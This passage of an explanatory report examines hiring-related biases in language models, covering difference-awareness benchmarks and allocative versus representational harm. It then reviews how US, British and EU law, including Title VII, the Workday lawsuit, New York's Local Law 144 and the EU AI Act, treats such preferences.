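GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two standard bias tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these questions. In nearly every case, instructions to be unbiased made models worse at recognizing differences. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

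The factual half of this argument is hard to dispute. A model that tells a user that the military has the same fitness requirements for men and women, as Claude did, has made a mistake, even if the answer sounds fair. But the value questions depend on premises that reasonable people reject. For example, someone who opposes affirmative action will disagree with the "correct" answer about management analysts. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the topics that fit their own values instead of averaging all eight.

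None of the eight topics covers the choice in a paired hiring audit, which is who should get an interview when two people are equally qualified. The affirmative action questions are about whether to make an effort to raise a group's representation, which an employer could do by advertising more widely. The legal questions include hiring, but only under specific exceptions such as the one for the synagogue. So the work shows that equal treatment is sometimes the wrong standard, but not that it is the wrong standard for ordinary resume screening.

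The scoring has a similar gap. The main score, difference awareness, is the share of correct answers among the questions where groups differ. A model that always singled out the disadvantaged group could score a perfect 1. To catch this, the researchers use a second score:

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The second score is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model picked one group or the other when it should have treated them alike. With 1,000 questions where the groups should be distinguished and 1,000 where they should be treated alike, the model that always singles out a group gets 1,000 / 2,000, or 0.5. More capable models did better on this score but not on the first.

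Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, 2026) think that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. For each value question, they had the model first decide whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, and then answer. This approach gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four topics. The alternatives included showing the model worked examples.

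That supports their explanation, though a prompt that made models more likely to distinguish between groups, correctly or not, would also raise this score. Even when the researchers supplied the correct decision for the first step, whether the groups differed, the final answers sometimes didn't improve or got worse.

Taken with the hiring audits, these results suggest that the same model can give too much weight to group differences in one task and too little in another. It may overlook a real difference in a question about the law, yet respond to an irrelevant name on a resume. Telling it to pay less attention to groups might therefore make its resume ratings fairer but its legal answers less accurate.

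### A lost job and a demeaning portrayal

AI fairness researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which a system gives someone less of a good such as a job or a loan, from representational harm, in which it portrays a group in a demeaning or distorted way. Most of the moral arguments above concern allocative harm. Compensation and offsetting make sense for jobs, because one can count jobs and give more of them to someone else. They make much less sense for portrayals, because a model that insults women in one conversation doesn't undo that harm by insulting men in another.

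A model can also favor a group in one respect and harm it in another. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2023 finding by Wan and colleagues that language models wrote warmer but less achievement-focused reference letters for women than for men. A company that used such a model to shortlist candidates and draft references could give women more interviews but weaker letters. If it audited only the shortlists, it would find the advantage and miss the weaker letters.

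Men face a version of the same problem in advice about personal conflicts, where Si and colleagues found that models were harsher toward male narrators. No one loses a job as a result, and one harsh reply to a man who behaved badly may do him little damage. But if models routinely treat men's misconduct as worse than the same misconduct by women, many users will get that view of men from a source they consult for advice. Antisubordination gives little reason to object, since men as a group are not subordinated, but Hellman's question about what the treatment expresses gives more reason.

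One kind of harm can also lead to the other. A lukewarm reference letter, for example, portrays a candidate unfavorably, which can lead an employer to hire someone else.

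## How does the law treat a preference in this direction?

American employment law generally forbids a preference for women or Black applicants just as it forbids one for men or White applicants. British and European law allow more favoring of underrepresented groups, but on conditions that an accidental preference in a model is unlikely to meet. A violation may be hard to prove, because US courts have not settled whether an unintended preference in software counts as intentional discrimination, and the usual numerical check on hiring tools would miss most gaps as small as those audits find.

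### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, an applicant argues that the employer intentionally treated them worse because of one of these traits. A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a test, screens out one group more than another, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

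A paired audit is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, while disparate impact claims usually depend on the selection rates of real applicants.

Title VII protects members of every group. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), a company fired two White workers accused of stealing cargo but kept a Black worker accused of the same theft. The Supreme Court held that the law protects White workers under the same standards as Black workers.

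Some lower courts still made these claims harder to bring. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025), five federal appeals circuits required members of a majority group to provide extra evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost under this rule after an Ohio state agency gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian woman and her existing job to a gay man. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the agency had discriminated.

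Federal law is less symmetrical on age and disability. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it lets employers favor older workers over younger ones. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without disabilities cannot sue an employer for favoring someone with a disability. A model that favored older or disabled applicants would create little legal risk for an employer under these laws, but the audits mostly find that models disfavor these applicants.

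### Can an employer discriminate intentionally without knowing it?

Paired audits fit the legal test for causation well. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An auditor does this by changing only the name on a resume. But an audit of invented resumes does not prove that the name affected a particular applicant's result. That applicant would need evidence about the employer's own system, preferably from rerunning the original application under another name.

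The requirement of intent is harder to meet. A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, and the employer may not know that the model responds to names. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, described below, the judge dismissed an intentional discrimination claim but allowed a disparate impact claim, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. An applicant could argue that an employer should not escape responsibility for a race-based decision by delegating it to software. That argument is stronger if the employer has learned of the gap from an audit. An employer that keeps the model *because* it favors women has the required intent.

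Some states are rejecting the excuse that the software made the decision. Since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

An employer could not defend the preference by showing that the model's inference about a group was accurate. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department required women to pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalization was true but still found the practice unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals. So even if women were more able on average than men with the same credentials, an employer could not give every woman extra credit for it.

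Outside employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, race, sex and other traits, so a lender would have good reason to worry about Claude's preference for minority religions in loan decisions.

### Could the preference count as affirmative action?

The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action under Title VII. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), it upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a factory's training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld a California county agency's decision to promote Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson. Both were well qualified, though Johnson had scored 75 in an interview and Joyce 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and its plan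 allowed managers to consider sex as one factor.

These plans responded to an obvious imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded the group. They were temporary and did not shut out White or male workers. Many lawyers doubt that today's Court would be as permissive, particularly since its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

An undisclosed preference in a model would be hard to defend even under the older cases, because the employer has not examined its workforce, found an imbalance or adopted a plan to correct it. The Court also approved plans meant to attain a balance, not to maintain one, but the models in Rozado's tests favored women even where women were already the majority. An employer could write a plan after discovering the preference, but would have to justify the size of the advantage and the jobs where it applies, neither of which the employer chose.

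Title VII also restricts how an employer can correct the problem. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which some public employment services ranked test takers only against others in the same racial group. A model's rating of a resume may well count as a test score. If so, an employer that finds the model favors women by 0.1 points cannot add 0.1 points to every man's rating.

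In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer is therefore on safer ground if it audits a model before using it and chooses a fix that treats every applicant alike, such as removing names or switching to another model. Karvonen and Marks tested an edit to a model's activations that might also qualify, but its legal status is less clear because it works by locating race and gender inside the model.

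### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratio

Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses the same arithmetic. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them each year, and must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

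impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but not age or disability. It sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

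Suppose a model selects 20% of men and 22.6% of women, so that women advance 13% more often, the figure that Wang and colleagues report for tuned models. The men's ratio is 20/22.6, or 1/1.13, which is about 0.88. That is comfortably above 0.8. Women would have to advance more than 25% more often before men's ratio fell below the line:

| How much more often the model selects women | Men's impact ratio | Below four-fifths? |
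|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | No |
| 13% | 0.88 | No |
| 25% | 0.80 | No |
| 26% | 0.79 | Yes |

The last row matches Claude 3 Haiku, the most extreme case in Gao and colleagues' audit. That model would fail only narrowly, and most of the others would pass easily.

Under the 1978 guidelines, a difference that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the example gives 2,000 men and 2,260 women, a difference that chance would almost never produce. With 100 of each, it gives about 20 men and 23 women, a difference that chance could easily produce.

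Selection rates can also be equal even when a model treats men and women differently. Suppose a larger share of male applicants have a license the job requires, so that a model with no gender preference would select 22.6% of men and 20% of women. If the model then makes women 13% more likely to advance, it selects 22.6% of each group, and the impact ratio is 1. A paired audit would still find the preference. A ratio below 0.8 may also come from differences between the applicants rather than from how the model treats them. Wang and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 focuses on aggregate discrimination, and they worry that such rules miss new inequalities between disadvantaged groups.

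An employer also cannot use its final hiring figures to excuse a biased step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at 68% of the White rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not defeat the claims of Black candidates who had failed the test. The same reasoning makes it risky for an employer to defend a screening model by saying its preference offsets bias in later interviews.

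### The Workday lawsuit

The most important American case about AI hiring tools concerns alleged discrimination against historically disadvantaged groups, rather than in their favor. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers manage job applications. He and three named plaintiffs who have since joined allege that the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

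The plaintiffs' claims about race and sex are the opposite of what most recent audits of chatbots find, while their claims about age and disability match the audits better. But the audits are little help in judging whether the plaintiffs are right, because the lawsuit concerns three features that compare applicants with job postings or suggest past applicants to recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says two different companies built these features using different data, and employers choose whether to turn them on.

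On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the challenged claims proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software penalizes signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

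The ruling on California law could also help plaintiffs who complain of a preference for women or minorities. California's statute protects men and White people too, so a man in Ohio might be able to sue a California company over software that favors women, even if the employer is also in Ohio. Lin was deciding only whether the allegations could go forward, not whether they were true. Workday denies them. It says its tools consider qualifications, not protected traits, and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

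The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and noted that two federal appeals courts had agreed. Lin rejected the argument, according to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Because the courts disagree, whether older applicants can challenge the age gaps that audits find may depend on where they sue.

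On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes that it says could include millions of applicants. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says that 112 of the employers had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, but the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

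Another ruling could make hidden preferences harder to expose. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies organize their testing this way. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A company could therefore know that its model favors one group while a rejected applicant has little way to find out. Claims Journal reports that lawsuits like this one are rare partly because many applicants do not know when employers use AI.

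### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration has moved federal enforcement away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close all pending disparate impact investigations. Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, sued to have her complaint reopened, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge the agency's decision.

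An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still bring disparate impact lawsuits themselves. The loss of EEOC enforcement may matter less for AI than for other areas, because the EEOC had never brought a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley in court, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted.

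Disparate treatment remains a federal enforcement priority, including treatment that disadvantages White people or men. In March 2025 guidance on diversity programs, the EEOC said it does not recognize "reverse" discrimination as a separate category and applies the same standard to every group. An employer whose model favors women may therefore draw more federal attention than one whose overall selection rates are lower for women, even if the gap in selection rates is larger.

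The federal government has also set conditions on the language models it buys. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

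The order sets conditions for federal purchases and does not regulate private employers. Its neutrality principle concerns judgments that developers intentionally encode, so it is unclear whether an unintended hiring preference would violate it. An agency that used such a model to screen its own applicants would still have to comply with Title VII.

### Positive action in Europe and Britain

European Union law lets employers favor an underrepresented sex in some close decisions. Two German cases set the limits for choosing between equally qualified candidates, which is also the choice in a paired audit. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen law that automatically gave the job to the woman wherever women held less than half the posts. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because the employer had to consider each candidate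 individually and could choose the man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favor.

A model that slightly favors women regardless of their share of the workforce would not satisfy *Marschall*. An employer could come closer to satisfying it by using a model only to identify equally qualified candidates, then having a person apply a published tie-break rule in jobs where women are underrepresented.

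Section 159 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 has similar conditions. An employer may prefer a candidate from a group that it reasonably thinks is disadvantaged or underrepresented, but only if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate and the choice is a proportionate way to address the disadvantage or underrepresentation. The employer must not have a policy of favoring the group. A screening model that gives every woman a small advantage looks very much like such a policy.

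In 2019 a British tribunal found that Cheshire Police had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a White heterosexual man. The force had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed the same hiring stages, but the tribunal found that they were not. An employer could make the same mistake by treating everyone above a model's cutoff as equally qualified.

British law also makes an unintended preference easier to challenge than American law does, because direct discrimination does not require a discriminatory motive. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, swam free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found that it had discriminated by sex. A court could apply similar reasoning to an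 employer that bought a model to find good accountants and unknowingly got one that favors women.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for companies that make or use hiring systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs among "high-risk" uses. Under draft guidelines described in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a person makes the final one.

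Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 10* also requires makers who train a model to examine their data for biases likely to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to reduce those biases. Employers who use a high-risk system will have to arrange human oversight and tell applicants that the employer is using it.

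The duty to look for bias applies in both directions, because EU law also prohibits discrimination against men outside the limits of positive action. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, but Article 10 is broad enough that a company could use paired audits to help meet its duties. Technical standards should eventually give more detail on how to comply. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

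None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool for years without meeting these duties, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply to its decisions.

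The same regulation makes auditing easier. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, which an auditor may need in order to compare how a system treats real applicants. A new Article 4a lets makers and users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterward. Paired audits with invented applicants usually need no such permission, so a company can already use them to test whether its model favors women or ethnic minorities.
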